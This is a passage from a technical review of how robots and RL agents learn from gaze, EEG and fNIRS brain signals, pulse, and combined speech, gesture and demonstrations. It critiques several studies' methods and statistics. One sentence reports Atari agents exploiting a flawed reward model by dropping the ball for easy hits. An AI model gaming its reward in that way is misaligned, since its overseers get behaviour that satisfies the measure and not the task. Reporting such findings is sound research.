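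The gaze predictions are computed only from text that the reward model already receives, so they contain no information about the particular person who judged the answers. They may still make general facts about reading easier for the model to use. As with AGIL, some of the gain could come from the additional network. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the improved reward model, so it is unclear whether the chatbot's answers would improve.

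Later studies measured real gaze. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) records 24 people reading preferred and rejected chatbot answers, and compares their eye movements with synthetic ones. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) reports a case where gaze does carry information about quality, because people compare two images side by side.

### Is gaze free?

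Banayeeanzade and colleagues call gaze a "freely available data source" because people look at things anyway, but later acknowledge that it may be costly to collect. Operators may have no extra work to do, but someone has to buy, calibrate and synchronise the equipment.

Zhang and colleagues calibrated their tracker on 16 points before every session and checked the same points afterwards. Sessions lasted at most 15 minutes, with at least 15 minutes of rest between them. The average error was less than 1 per cent of the screen. They needed this accuracy because many objects in Atari games are tiny. Pani and colleagues calibrated the tracker for each operator, calibrated the robot's cameras separately and added hardware to synchronise the recordings. Their program also had to locate a point from one camera's image in the other cameras' images. For the wrist cameras, it succeeded 71 to 79 per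 cent of the time and otherwise defaulted to the centre as the place where the operator was looking.

Chang and colleagues argue that because earlier studies relied on special equipment, they were a poor guide to whether gaze from the general public could help language models. Their own study used crowdworkers who took part online. Collecting gaze for fewer recordings is another way to save money. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that GABRIL still worked reasonably well in two Atari games when only 20 per cent of the recordings included gaze.

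### When the eyes are a poor guide

People can look at one thing while thinking about another, and a sudden movement can draw their eyes even if it is irrelevant to the task. Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded any recording in which the player was distracted, which would be harder to do in a busy kitchen. People can also overlook something important to the task. In one Atari-HEAD example, a player was looking at a red car when a pink one hit their character, so a gaze map from that moment would direct the agent to the wrong car.

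Even attentive people may look at things that don't help a robot. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, had 16 people move cutlery with their own hands and with various teaching devices. In one setup, the person moved one robot arm and a second arm copied it from some distance away. People could not feel what the second arm was doing, so they watched its gripper more and looked less at the cutlery and its destination.

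The researchers then trained imitation policies on the same demonstrations with gaze from different sources. The success rates, from 16 attempts each, were:

| Source of gaze | Pick up | Put down | Pick up, with clutter | Put down, with clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 94% | 19% | 38% |
| People using their own hands | 75% | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| People using the copying arm | 0% | 19% | 0% | 19% |

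Pani's operators also controlled a robot through a copying arm, yet their gaze improved every task. One likely reason is that Ishida's program relied more on gaze. It covered the areas away from the predicted gaze with an artificial pattern, so a wrong prediction could hide the fork from the policy. Pani's program only guided the model's attention slightly, and it also did badly when the researchers made this guidance too strong. Pani's operators also had a different view, because they watched the robot's own camera images.

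Telling people to look at the objects partly corrected their gaze in Ishida's experiment. But it increased the workload for those wearing headsets.

### Gaze or more demonstrations

A laboratory could also spend the money for eye tracking on more demonstrations. Saran and Short found that gaze still helped with 20 times as much data, but they compared agents trained on equal amounts of play. Pani and colleagues, who collected 300 demonstrations for each task, also compared agents trained on equal amounts. If eye tracking added 10 per cent to the cost of each demonstration, a fair test would compare 300 demonstrations with gaze against 330 without.

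Gaze is most likely to pass such a test when every demonstration contains the same misleading clue. More recordings of the car would not teach a network to ignore the brake light, because the light would come on every time the driver braked. A designer who knows about the light could cover it, but gaze might also help with misleading clues that nobody has noticed.

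## Experiments that read brain and body signals

A person's brain responds to a perceived error, such as a robot arm moving too close to a bottle, within about half a second, without the person having to press, say or move anything. An eye tracker can show that they are watching the bottle, but not whether they think the arm is too close to it. Their face may not show this either, since some people hardly react visibly.

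In a few live studies, a robot has learned from the brain responses of a person watching it. Other experiments replay recorded signals, which makes long training runs practical but makes it unclear how the signals relate to the agent's behaviour.

### An error response on the scalp

When many nerve cells receive signals at the same moment, the voltage on the scalp changes slightly. EEG measures these changes through electrodes, usually fitted in a cap. Poole and Lee explain that EEG can register changes within milliseconds but shows only roughly where in the brain they began.

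An error-related potential (ErrP) is a short pattern in this voltage that follows an error the person has made or noticed. It typically has a negative peak within 300 milliseconds and a positive peak within 500, but the timing and shape vary with the task. Researchers make the pattern visible by averaging many recordings, so that unrelated brain activity cancels out. But a learning agent needs feedback on a single movement, so a program must detect the ErrP in a single recording. In *Errare machinale est*, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) reviewed more than a decade of research and found consistent evidence that programs can do this.

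The decoder that does this first needs calibration on labelled examples. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) calibrated a separate decoder for each person:

1. The person watched a device make about 350 movements. They knew which target it should reach, and at first one movement in five went the wrong way.
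2. The program filtered each recording to keep only slow changes, between 1 and 10 cycles per second.
3. It cut out the period from 200 to 800 milliseconds after each movement began. The readings from eight electrodes gave 312 numbers per movement.
4. It kept the numbers that best separated errors from correct movements, about 36 on average.
5. It fitted a weight to each of these numbers.

The decoder then classifies a new movement by the sign of

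score = w · x + b

where x is the list of numbers, w the weights and b a constant.

Eye movements also produce voltages on the scalp. If every wrong movement went left, the decoder could learn to detect people looking left. Iturrate and colleagues therefore included both right and wrong movements in each direction during calibration. They also tried to decode the direction of a movement from the same features, and were correct 49 to 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

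### From a probability to a reward

The simplest reward is +1 when the decoder finds no error and −1 when it does. This treats a doubtful reading like a certain one. In the simulated arm experiment described at the start of this report, Kim, Shin and Lee instead used the decoder's estimated probability of an error, p:

r = 1 − p

A movement with a 20 per cent probability of error receives a reward of 0.8, and one with a 70 per cent probability receives 0.3. The program adds this reward to the task's own rewards and penalties.

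The estimate can be badly off if errors were more common during calibration than they are during learning. Suppose a decoder learned from equal numbers of right and wrong movements and now gives p = 0.6. If only one in ten of the arm's movements is wrong, the odds of an error are really

(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.17

which is a probability of about 14 per cent. The movement should earn 0.86 but earns 0.4. As an arm improves and makes fewer mistakes, a decoder with fixed settings will therefore tend to judge it too harshly.

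### An arm that learned from its observer

Iturrate and colleagues tested live learning with 12 able-bodied volunteers, who each taught three devices on different days: a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real robot arm. The cursor moved left or right along a row of nine squares. Both arms could move up, down, left or right among 13 positions. The real arm stood two metres from the volunteer and pointed at places on a transparent panel.

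Only the volunteer knew the target. The device began by moving at random and learned by Q-learning. The decoder gave it a reward of +1 or −1 after every movement. Each time the device reached the target, the program moved it to a new starting position. A run lasted 100 movements.

| Device | Decoder accuracy | Targets reached per run | Path length late in the run (shortest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
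| Cursor | 73.8% | 12.4 | 1.19 |
| Simulated arm | 72.5% | 12.5 | 2.00 |
| Real arm | 74.3% | 12.8 | 1.97 |

A device that moved at random would have reached the target only about 2.3 times. Both arms still took about twice as many steps as necessary, partly because the program kept choosing at least a fifth of the movements at random to explore.

A decoder that is wrong about a quarter of the time can teach this task because the errors partly cancel. If rewards are +1 or −1 and the decoder is right 74 per cent of the time for both kinds of movement, a good movement receives an average reward of 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 and a bad one receives −0.48. The agent can tell good movements from bad ones after a few repetitions, as long as the decoder doesn't keep making the same mistake about the same movement.

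The two arms also learned to reach targets on the left and right, although calibration had used only targets at the top and bottom. They reached these new targets 14.4 and 12.5 times per run, so the decoder had generalized beyond the calibration positions. The agent, however, started learning from scratch for each target.

This method would be hard to extend to Kim, Shin and Lee's simulated arm, which has to carry a can past a bottle. Iturrate's agent had at most 52 values to learn, one for each of four directions at 13 positions. Kim, Shin and Lee's arm trained for 150,000 steps. If it moved about every 3.25 seconds, as Iturrate's arms did, someone would have to watch it for about 135 hours.

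### Teaching a robot the meaning of gestures

*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) used ErrPs to teach a robot arm what hand gestures meant. A person made a gesture, and the robot moved left, right or forward. If the person noticed that the movement did not match the gesture, the resulting ErrP signalled the error to the program.

Seven people taught a simulated arm and seven taught a real one; two people did both. The program examined two overlapping stretches of EEG after each movement began. It gave a reward of 1 if it found no sign of an error in either, and 0 otherwise. This made it less likely to reward a mistake, but it also caused more false alarms.

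Balanced accuracy, the average of the decoder's accuracy on errors and on correct movements, was 91 per cent with the simulated arm and 90 per cent with the real one. The simulated arm chose correctly in 89 per cent of its movements (90 per person), and the real arm in 92 per cent (60 per person). These figures are much higher than Iturrate's, but the real arm made only 34 mistakes across all seven people, so the half of its decoder's score that measures accuracy on errors depends on very little data.

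Before each session, the researchers trained the learning program on another person's gestures with perfect simulated feedback, so the high success rates do not come from brain signals alone. Two results suggest that the signals mattered. The simulated arm made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first. With the real arm, the two people whose ErrPs the decoder missed most often also had the robots that made the most mistakes. A robot with the same training but random feedback would have provided a clearer comparison.

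One person taught the simulated arm without this preparation, and learning was still stable. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues later studied learning with and without prior knowledge in more detail in *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (2020).

In the real-arm experiment, the researchers did not tell people which gesture to make, so the robot had to find out what each person wanted at that moment. This is an advantage over most other experiments in this section, such as Iturrate's, in which the researchers chose the target.

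### Brain responses or key presses

A person who can press a key can give a simple "yes" or "no" instead of relying on ErrPs. *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of feedback using a simulated arm that moved a block around a wall.

Their method, which builds on work by Akinola and colleagues from 2020, avoids having someone watch the whole of training:

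1. The program calibrates an ErrP decoder.
2. The person watches the robot for a limited time, and a neural network learns which movements they consider correct.
3. The robot learns from the task's own reward, with this network guiding its early exploration.

The signal affects which movements the robot tries, and the final policy depends on the task reward. An inaccurate decoder would therefore waste time but would be less likely to teach the robot the wrong goal.

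Three people taught the robot through their brain responses and three by pressing "y" or "n". Vukelić and colleagues report that the brain signals significantly sped up learning and that the results were comparable to those from key presses. But with three people in each group, the experiment could easily miss a substantial difference. The task also required little personal judgement, because a green arrow showed the best direction before each movement and people only had to notice whether the robot followed it.

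### Recordings of people who never saw the arm

Kim, Shin and Lee's robot arm reached a 39 per cent success rate without an observer, by learning from recordings of 12 people who had watched another robot.

Kim, Shin and Lee cite *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* by Ehrlich and Cheng (2018) as the source of their recordings. The task in that experiment was very different from one in which a can passes too close to a bottle. A square appeared to the left, to the right or above, and the participant pressed the matching arrow key. A small humanoid robot then turned its head towards the square or, as a deliberate error, away from it. In a second version, a cursor moved instead of the robot's head.

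Ehrlich and Cheng's decoders were right 90.6 per cent of the time for the cursor but only 69 per cent for the robot, although the procedure was otherwise the same. A decoder trained on the cursor detected only 35 per cent of the errors when applied to the robot. Ehrlich and Cheng advise recalibrating a decoder before using it for a new task. Their advice matters here because the cursor and the robot's head are much more alike than a head turn and a route past a bottle.

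Kim, Shin and Lee trained each person's decoder on the other 11 people and report accuracies mostly between 70 and 90 per cent. That is surprisingly good for decoders trained without the person's own data, which Ehrlich and Cheng had used. One reason may be the newer type of neural network. Another may be that the decoder could also learn from people's responses to a green or red frame, which appeared around the square a third of a second after the robot's head began to turn and showed whether the turn was correct. The decoder used two seconds of EEG, which would include those responses.

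The most important question is how the program chose, after each movement of the simulated arm, between a recording of someone seeing an error and one of someone seeing a correct action. Kim, Shin and Lee write that they fed the decoder "time-aligned" segments but do not explain what they aligned them with. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiment, does not explain this either.

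The meaning of the result depends on this missing rule. The program may have selected an error recording whenever the arm did something the researchers had defined as wrong. If so, the recordings only added realistic noise to the researchers' own judgement. The 39 per cent would then show that an arm can learn from a signal as unreliable as real EEG, but not how far people want it to stay from a bottle.

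If the program instead played the recordings in a fixed order, whatever the arm did, the reward contained no information about which movements were better. Any improvement would then need another explanation, such as a change in how the arm explored. Training a second arm on the same recordings in shuffled order would help test whether the brain responses guided learning. They could not have done so if the second arm learned equally well.

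The researchers' measurements don't settle it either. The robot arm trained with EEG strayed slightly less from an ideal path than the arm whose reward depended only on success and collisions (0.45 against 0.52), but its route was no more direct. Neither measure shows how far the arm stayed from each obstacle.

### How much weight to give the signal

In November 2025, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied the influence of the EEG in a similar task. They changed the reward so that a reading of 50 per cent counted as neutral:

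total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

| Weight on the brain signal (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.9 |

A moderate weight helped, but with a high weight the arm succeeded less often than if it had ignored the brain signal. Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that a high weight amplifies the decoder's mistakes and makes the arm too cautious. The low number of collisions at a weight of 0.5 fits this explanation, but collisions varied so much between attempts that the difference may be due to chance. Success rates also varied widely, so a weight of 0.3 may not really be better than 0.1.

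Of the weights tested in the earlier experiment (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7), 0.7 worked best. A designer therefore cannot reuse the right weight from one experiment in the next. Finding a new one takes repeated training runs, which reduces the advantage over tuning a hand-written reward.

The arm without brain signals also did better in the follow-up, where training lasted 250,000 steps instead of 150,000. It succeeded 22 per cent of the time, whereas in the first experiment it never succeeded late in training. EEG's advantage in the first experiment may therefore have been partly a head start that longer training would have reduced. The follow-up used the same recordings, which the program "streamed sequentially", and the researchers again give no rule for matching them to movements.

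### Measuring blood flow with light

An fNIRS headband shines infrared light into the forehead and measures how much returns. Oxygenated blood absorbs this light differently from deoxygenated blood. fNIRS locates brain activity more precisely than EEG and is less affected by movement.

The blood-flow signal is also much slower. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) put the delay at five to seven seconds. An arm that moved every three seconds would make about two more movements before the signal reflected the first. The signal is therefore better suited to detecting a period of poor behaviour than a single mistake.

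In the experiment, twenty-five people watched or controlled a robot arm and two simple games for two to five minutes at a time. When people watched, the agent began well, then at some point started to fail and kept failing until the end of the attempt. The robot arm might glide to the wrong place, or jerk and drop the block. The decoder used several seconds of data to classify the agent's behaviour as good or bad.

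For people watching the robot, the decoder's F1 score was 0.72 when the training data included other recordings of the same people. The score fell to 0.54 for a person whose data was not used in training, where guessing would give 0.50. Adding a fifth of the new person's data to the training set raised the score only to 0.57. The 0.72 score may be too high because consecutive segments of data overlapped. If the researchers assigned segments at random to training and testing, some test segments shared several seconds of signal with training segments.

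### What the noise test shows

These recordings are the basis of the July 2026 experiment by Santaniello and colleagues, which used data from 21 of the participants. As described earlier, a simulated robot learned faster when the decoded signal changed its Q-values, but gained little or nothing when the signal changed its reward. For Q-values, the program calculated

Q′ = β(Q + cμ)

where c is the decoder's confidence, μ is the typical value for actions in the class it chose, and β is a scaling factor.

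The signal helped most when the robot received the recorded data at the start of training. It no longer helped if the researchers waited to provide the data until the robot was succeeding in more than about 20 per cent of attempts.

The gain also shrank when the researchers randomly reversed some of the decoder's answers, which is good evidence that the answers contributed to the gain. Kim, Shin and Lee's experiment has no equivalent test.

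A two-class decoder with half its answers reversed at random is no more accurate than guessing. Santaniello and colleagues report that the robot did about as well with this decoder as with a three-class decoder. When people had only watched the robot, the three-class decoder still beat the baseline in most comparisons. Part of the gain may therefore have come simply from changing the Q-values, regardless of what the brain signal indicated.

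Santaniello and colleagues trained the decoder on "all available participant data" and then used the participants' recordings to guide the robot. If these were the same recordings, the decoder could partly reproduce labels it had already seen. The noise test cannot rule this out, because reversing the decoder's answers would remove that advantage too. A stricter test would use only recordings from people left out of the decoder's training, and the F1 score of 0.54 suggests that the robot would gain much less.

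### Whose judgement the decoder learns

In the fNIRS experiments, the researchers labelled actions by comparing them with the choices of near-optimal policies. None of the labels came from the participants, and Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not reflect what the participants thought.

Suppose the arm takes a wide detour round the bottle. The person watching is pleased, but the near-optimal policy takes the shorter route, so the program labels the detour as poor. If this happens often, the decoder learns to report the person's approval as disapproval. Because the tests use the same labels, the decoder can score well and still fail in the cases where human feedback would be most useful.

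The decoder may also have learned to recognise something other than a judgement. Watching a robot throw a block is surprising, and people who steer a robot badly may be concentrating harder or struggling with the controls. Any of these could change blood flow in the front of the brain and so help the decoder predict the labels.

ErrP experiments have a milder version of this problem. An ErrP is a response to an error as the person perceives it, but researchers usually calibrate the decoder with errors so obvious that everyone would agree on them. Ehrlich and Cheng leave open whether the results extend to cases that depend on personal interpretation. Researchers could test this by having people rate routes, then looking only at the routes where the ratings disagree with the near-optimal policy. If the decoder's output still matched the ratings on those routes, it would be measuring people's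 own judgement.

### Pulse and other bodily signals

The body also reacts to danger. Stress narrows blood vessels in the skin, which weakens the pulse measured at a fingertip. For *Visceral Machines* (2019), McDuff and Kapoor recorded drivers' pulses in a simulator and trained a network to predict this response from the view of the road. They used the prediction as an extra reward for a driving agent, which learned faster and had fewer collisions during training.

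Like the predicted smiles described earlier, this reward needs no person present once the network is trained. A vehicle using it covered little ground per second in Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor's later comparison, so it also seems to make the vehicle cautious, which is more useful near hazards than on an empty road.

A pulse is even harder to interpret than an ErrP. Exercise, caffeine or excitement can change it, and it changes too slowly to be matched to one movement of a robot arm. Some EEG signals have similar limits. Poole and Lee describe research that links attention and frustration to different combinations of brain rhythms. A frustrated person may want the robot to behave differently, but the rhythm alone doesn't show what the robot did wrong, or whether it caused the frustration.

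### Equipment and calibration

The best-known EEG caps need conductive gel under each electrode. In a first study of 16 people, Vukelić and colleagues compared such a cap with dry electrodes, which are quicker to put on. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the decoder scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct movement. The AUC was 0.91 with either 64 or 16 gel electrodes, and 0.84 with 20 dry ones. Different people wore the two kinds of cap, so the electrodes may not explain the whole difference. The result with gel electrodes suggests that a laboratory can use far fewer of them without losing accuracy.

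Movement remains a problem for these recordings. Iturrate and colleagues asked people to save blinks and eye movements for the breaks. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues had to exclude one person because the cap slipped. The review *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* covers 13 studies, all conducted in laboratories.

Calibration can take more time than the signal saves. In Iturrate's experiment, it took 25 minutes on average and up to 45, while teaching a robot arm all four targets took 400 movements, or about 22 minutes. Someone who could press a button could have taught the arm that way in less time than it took to calibrate the decoder, and with fewer wrong signals. Brain signals would save time only if the same decoder kept working for many tasks or days. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues found that a decoder trained while people watched a robot still worked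 when they controlled the robot with gestures, which is encouraging. Ehrlich and Cheng's result suggests that decoders will not always transfer like this.

Watching also takes effort. Nine other people rated the workload of Iturrate's three tasks at 28, 42 and 47 out of 100, with the real arm rated highest. The volunteers had to judge every movement, even though they didn't have to report their judgements. In Santaniello, Russell and colleagues' experiment, watching was less demanding than steering, but some people called watching the games "boring", and boredom could weaken the response that the decoder uses.

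### People who cannot speak or move

The case for brain signals is much stronger when a person has no easy alternative. Buttons, speech and facial expressions all require muscle control, which conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis can take away. For someone with severe paralysis, being able to correct a robot arm may be well worth 25 minutes of calibration.

Most of the people in these experiments were healthy volunteers, but *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes a study by Roset and colleagues that included people with spinal cord injuries. One decoder in their system tried to read from brain activity whether the person wanted to open or close a hand. A second decoder detected ErrPs, which the system used to correct the first. The second decoder was 64.2 per cent accurate for people with spinal cord injuries and 68.8 per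 cent accurate for the control group. Over four sessions on different days, the first decoder improved from chance to nearly the same accuracy as the second.

At 64 per cent accuracy, the decoder misclassifies more than one response in three. A user who can speak may be able to tell a carer that the arm has learned the wrong thing, but someone who depends entirely on brain signals would have to correct the decoder's mistakes through the same decoder. These users would need a slower but more reliable way to confirm or undo what the arm has learned, and a way to stop the arm at once.

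## Experiments that combine speech, gesture and other signals

Researchers use "multi-modal" for two quite different ways of combining signals such as speech, pointing and pushing a robot arm. Most people can give all three within a few seconds, but someone with severe paralysis may have only one way to correct the arm.

A person can send one message through several channels, for example by saying "flour" while pointing at the flour. If the program interpreted speech and gestures perfectly, either would be enough, so the extra channel mainly helps when the program misinterprets one of them. A person can also send several kinds of message about one goal, such as a demonstration followed by a few comparisons. Each can add information the other lacks, even if the program interprets both correctly.

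### Two rules for combining speech and gesture

The speech and gesture decoders may disagree about which object a person means when both signals are ambiguous. For example, a person might say "flour" to a robot that is helping to make pancake batter, and point at the flour, which is on a shelf next to a flower. The two words sound almost the same, and the objects are so close together that pointing at either one looks similar.

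Cruz, Parisi and Wermter (2018), in *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple rule for such cases. Each decoder gives its most likely label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The program then combines them:

1. It takes the label with the higher confidence.
2. It calculates φ, which is the sum of the two confidences if the labels agree and the difference between them if they do not.
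3. It sets the combined confidence to ln(1 + φ) and rescales it to between 0 and 1.
4. It ignores the advice if the combined confidence is below a threshold.

Agreement therefore raises the confidence, and conflict lowers it. Trick, Herbert and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Fusion of Multimodal Advice*, object that the formula has no mathematical foundation, is designed for exactly two channels and discards everything except each decoder's first choice. Their own program uses the probability that each decoder gives to every action. It multiplies these probabilities, leaves out any action the robot cannot take at that moment, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

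P(action | speech, gesture) ∝ P(action | speech) × P(action | gesture)

With invented readings for the pancake example, the calculation looks like this:

| Object | Speech decoder | Gesture decoder | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.210 | 0.53 |
| Flower | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.186 | 0.47 |
| Milk | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

Cruz's rule compares only 0.60 with 0.62, so it selects the flower. Because the labels conflict, φ is 0.02 and the combined confidence is also about 0.02. With a threshold of 0.25, which worked best in Cruz's experiment, the robot would ignore the advice and choose for itself. The Bayesian rule favours the flour because flour is twice as likely as flower according to the speech decoder, while flower is only 1.8 times as likely as flour according to the gesture decoder.

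That is a narrow margin, and Trick's program picks an action at random, weighted by the combined probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. The robot would therefore still reach for the flower 47 per cent of the time. Trick and colleagues chose this method because it makes the robot try plausible alternatives when the decoders are unsure.

Some earlier systems average the probabilities from each channel, including some that learned to entertain people by detecting laughter in their faces and voices. If both decoders give a 70 per cent probability of laughter, the average is still 70 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities and normalising gives 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84 per cent, because two independent decoders are less likely to both be wrong than one is alone.

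### When both decoders make the same mistake

The multiplication is correct if all actions are equally likely beforehand and if a mistake by one decoder does not make a mistake by the other more likely. In the extreme case of shared errors, the gesture decoder would be a copy of the speech decoder. It would add no information, yet multiplying would raise the probability of flour from 60 per cent to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 78 per cent. A second copy would raise it to 89 per cent.

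Speech and gesture decoders are different, but both can fail at once, for example when someone turns away from the robot, muffling their words and hiding their arm. Designers could check for this by counting how often both decoders fail on the same recording. If each is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independent errors would coincide in 4 per cent of cases. Trick and colleagues leave such correlations to future work. No rule for combining decoders can help if the person absent-mindedly says "flower" and points at one, because both channels carry the same wrong message.

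### Cleaning a table

Cruz and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated robot that had to wipe both halves of a table, moving a goblet out of the way in between. They recorded a teacher giving seven pieces of advice, such as "go left", "grasp" and "wipe", four times each. The program replayed this advice to 100 agents on about 30 per cent of steps.

Agents that received only speech learned about as fast as agents that received only gestures. Agents that received both learned faster and collected more reward. Showing that a second channel helps requires this comparison, although all 100 agents learned from recordings of the same teacher.

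The two confidence scores were not really comparable. The speech score measured how closely the sounds matched an allowed sentence, so a ten-sound sentence with two wrong sounds scored 0.8. The gesture score was the share of the last five readings that agreed, so four out of five also scored 0.8. The rule compares the scores directly, even though speech and gesture predictions with the same score may not be equally accurate. The Bayesian rule has a similar weakness, since it works properly only if a decoder that gives a probability of 0.8 is right about 80 per cent of the time.

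Cruz and colleagues also trained a network to identify actions that would make the task impossible to finish. The robot could then reject bad advice even when it had recognised the words and the gesture correctly. When this network was always available, agents reached almost the same reward with or without a teacher. But the network had learned from all 371 combinations of situation and action in the task, which would be impossible in a real kitchen.

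### One faulty decoder

Trick and colleagues first compared the two rules on a small grid, where an agent had to reach a flag without falling into a fire. A program generated the decoders' outputs during the first 10 attempts. When both decoders were right, the two rules sped up learning by a similar amount.

When one decoder was always right and the other confused left with right, agents learned significantly faster with the Bayesian rule than with Cruz's. When the faulty decoder also confused up with down, so that it was never right, Cruz's rule was no better than having no teacher, while the Bayesian rule still helped. The Bayesian rule also did best when both decoders failed together in a fifth of cases. Adding a third decoder that was right 60 per cent of the time improved learning further.

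An agent that used only the good decoder might have done even better, but the experiment did not include one. Both rules also use each decoder's confidence scores without adjusting for how often it has been wrong. A program could instead estimate each decoder's accuracy during learning, as the Pac-Man method described earlier did for each of its trainers.

### Teaching a robot to make pancake batter

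Ten people then used set keywords and gestures to teach a real robot arm to fetch milk and flour and pour them into a bowl. To make mistakes likely, Trick and colleagues placed a flower next to the flour, and a bread roll on the same shelf because "roll" sounds like "bowl". The robot had no action for putting an object back, so if it picked up the flower, the attempt failed.

Each person gave advice during 20 attempts with each rule, and half of the people started with the Bayesian rule. The agent then finished learning alone, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs.

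For all ten people, agents using the Bayesian rule learned faster than agents without a teacher. The Bayesian rule did better than Cruz's rule for six people and about equally well for four. For those four, one decoder recognised "flour" accurately and with high confidence, so the choice of rule made little difference. For one of the other six, the gesture decoder favoured the flower, while the less certain speech decoder favoured the flour. Cruz's rule followed the gesture decoder and often failed.

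Trick and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the difference between the two rules. A two-sided test on ten people cannot give a value below about 0.002, so they probably counted repeated runs as separate results. Without the four ties, six wins out of six would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time, which is still reasonable evidence for the Bayesian rule. As in the grid, no agent learned from speech or gestures alone, so the experiment shows which rule is better for combining two unreliable decoders, but not how much people gained by using both channels.

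### A demonstration followed by comparisons

Combining different kinds of message can help even when no decoder is involved. The simulated experiments described earlier, which merged six kinds of feedback, had mixed results. Studies that use demonstrations and comparisons for different purposes report clearer gains.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, an agent first imitates an expert's recorded games, then learns from a reward model trained on comparisons between clips of its own play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. Demonstrations helped agents reach parts of the game that produced clips worth comparing.

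Across nine games, adding demonstrations to comparisons typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. In Qbert, agents trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents trained with 6,800 comparisons alone. At the paper's rate of 750 comparisons an hour, that is about 3 hours of teaching, including 84 minutes of demonstrations, instead of 9.

These are estimates, because a program supplied most of the comparisons. When contractors made the comparisons, the results were similar in most games, better in one and clearly worse in three. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, even over clips in which it scored, so the reward model sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart.

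Demonstrations can also limit an agent's performance. In the racing game Enduro, agents easily outplayed the expert, and imitating the expert made them worse. In another test, the program generated comparisons automatically by assuming that any clip from the expert was better than an early clip from the agent. This helped in three games that are hard to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the expert had played badly.

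Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, combine the two signals in a different way. They extend a method from Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, which uses demonstrations to narrow down the possible rewards before the program asks any questions. Since both signals fit the reward-rational formula, the program can multiply their probabilities, much as Trick's does. The difference is that it calculates a probability for each possible set of reward weights, w, rather than for each action:

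P(w | signals) ∝ P(demonstration | w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × …

In simulations, one demonstration plus 10 comparisons estimated the reward as accurately as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar lander task and 20 with a robot arm, so the demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. If each comparison took four seconds, as with Christiano's contractors, that would save 40 to 100 seconds, and giving the demonstration could easily take longer. The saving would be much larger if each comparison took 45 seconds, the time Bıyık's program needed to prepare one in a study with real people.

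More demonstrations did not always help. With the robot arm, three were worse than one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the arm demonstrations, which made the program more confident in a wrong estimate.

The order of the signals matters too. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, if people follow the Boltzmann model, starting with the demonstration gives at least as much information as ending with it. The demonstration itself is equally informative whenever it comes, but the program can use it to choose better questions. In simulations, this advantage was consistent but small.

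Fifteen people also taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block. Each person tried two methods, one with five demonstrations and the other with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought the robot did the task better after the mixed method and preferred to use it in future, but they did not find it significantly easier. Many had trouble steering the arm with a keyboard, which made the five-demonstration method worse. The study therefore shows that comparisons can make up for poor demonstrations. Because nobody taught with comparisons alone, it does not show that a person's demonstration reduces the number of comparisons needed.

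### Words that explain a push

Speech can also clarify what a physical correction means. If a push away from a bottle also happens to lift the can, saying "stay away from the bottle" could stop the program from learning a preference about height.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use a large language model to turn such a sentence into numbers. The model first identifies which features the sentence is about. It then estimates how much each feature's weight should change, μ, and how precisely the sentence specifies that change. The program combines this with the push:

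change in weight = (v × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λv + 1)

ΔΦ is the push's effect on the feature. The number v is small if the words are precise and large if they are vague. Λ is large for features that the sentence does not mention, which keeps their weights almost fixed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the push increases both clearance and height by 1 unit. On its own, with Λ = 1 for both, it would raise each weight by 1. The person also says "stay away from the bottle", which the language model converts to μ = 2 for clearance, with v = 0.1. The clearance weight rises by 2.1/1.1, or about 1.9. For height, which the sentence does not mention, μ = 0, v = 10 and Λ = 100, so the weight rises by only 0.01. If the sentence had also been vague about clearance, with v = 10, the clearance weight would have risen by about 1.1, almost the same as with the push alone.

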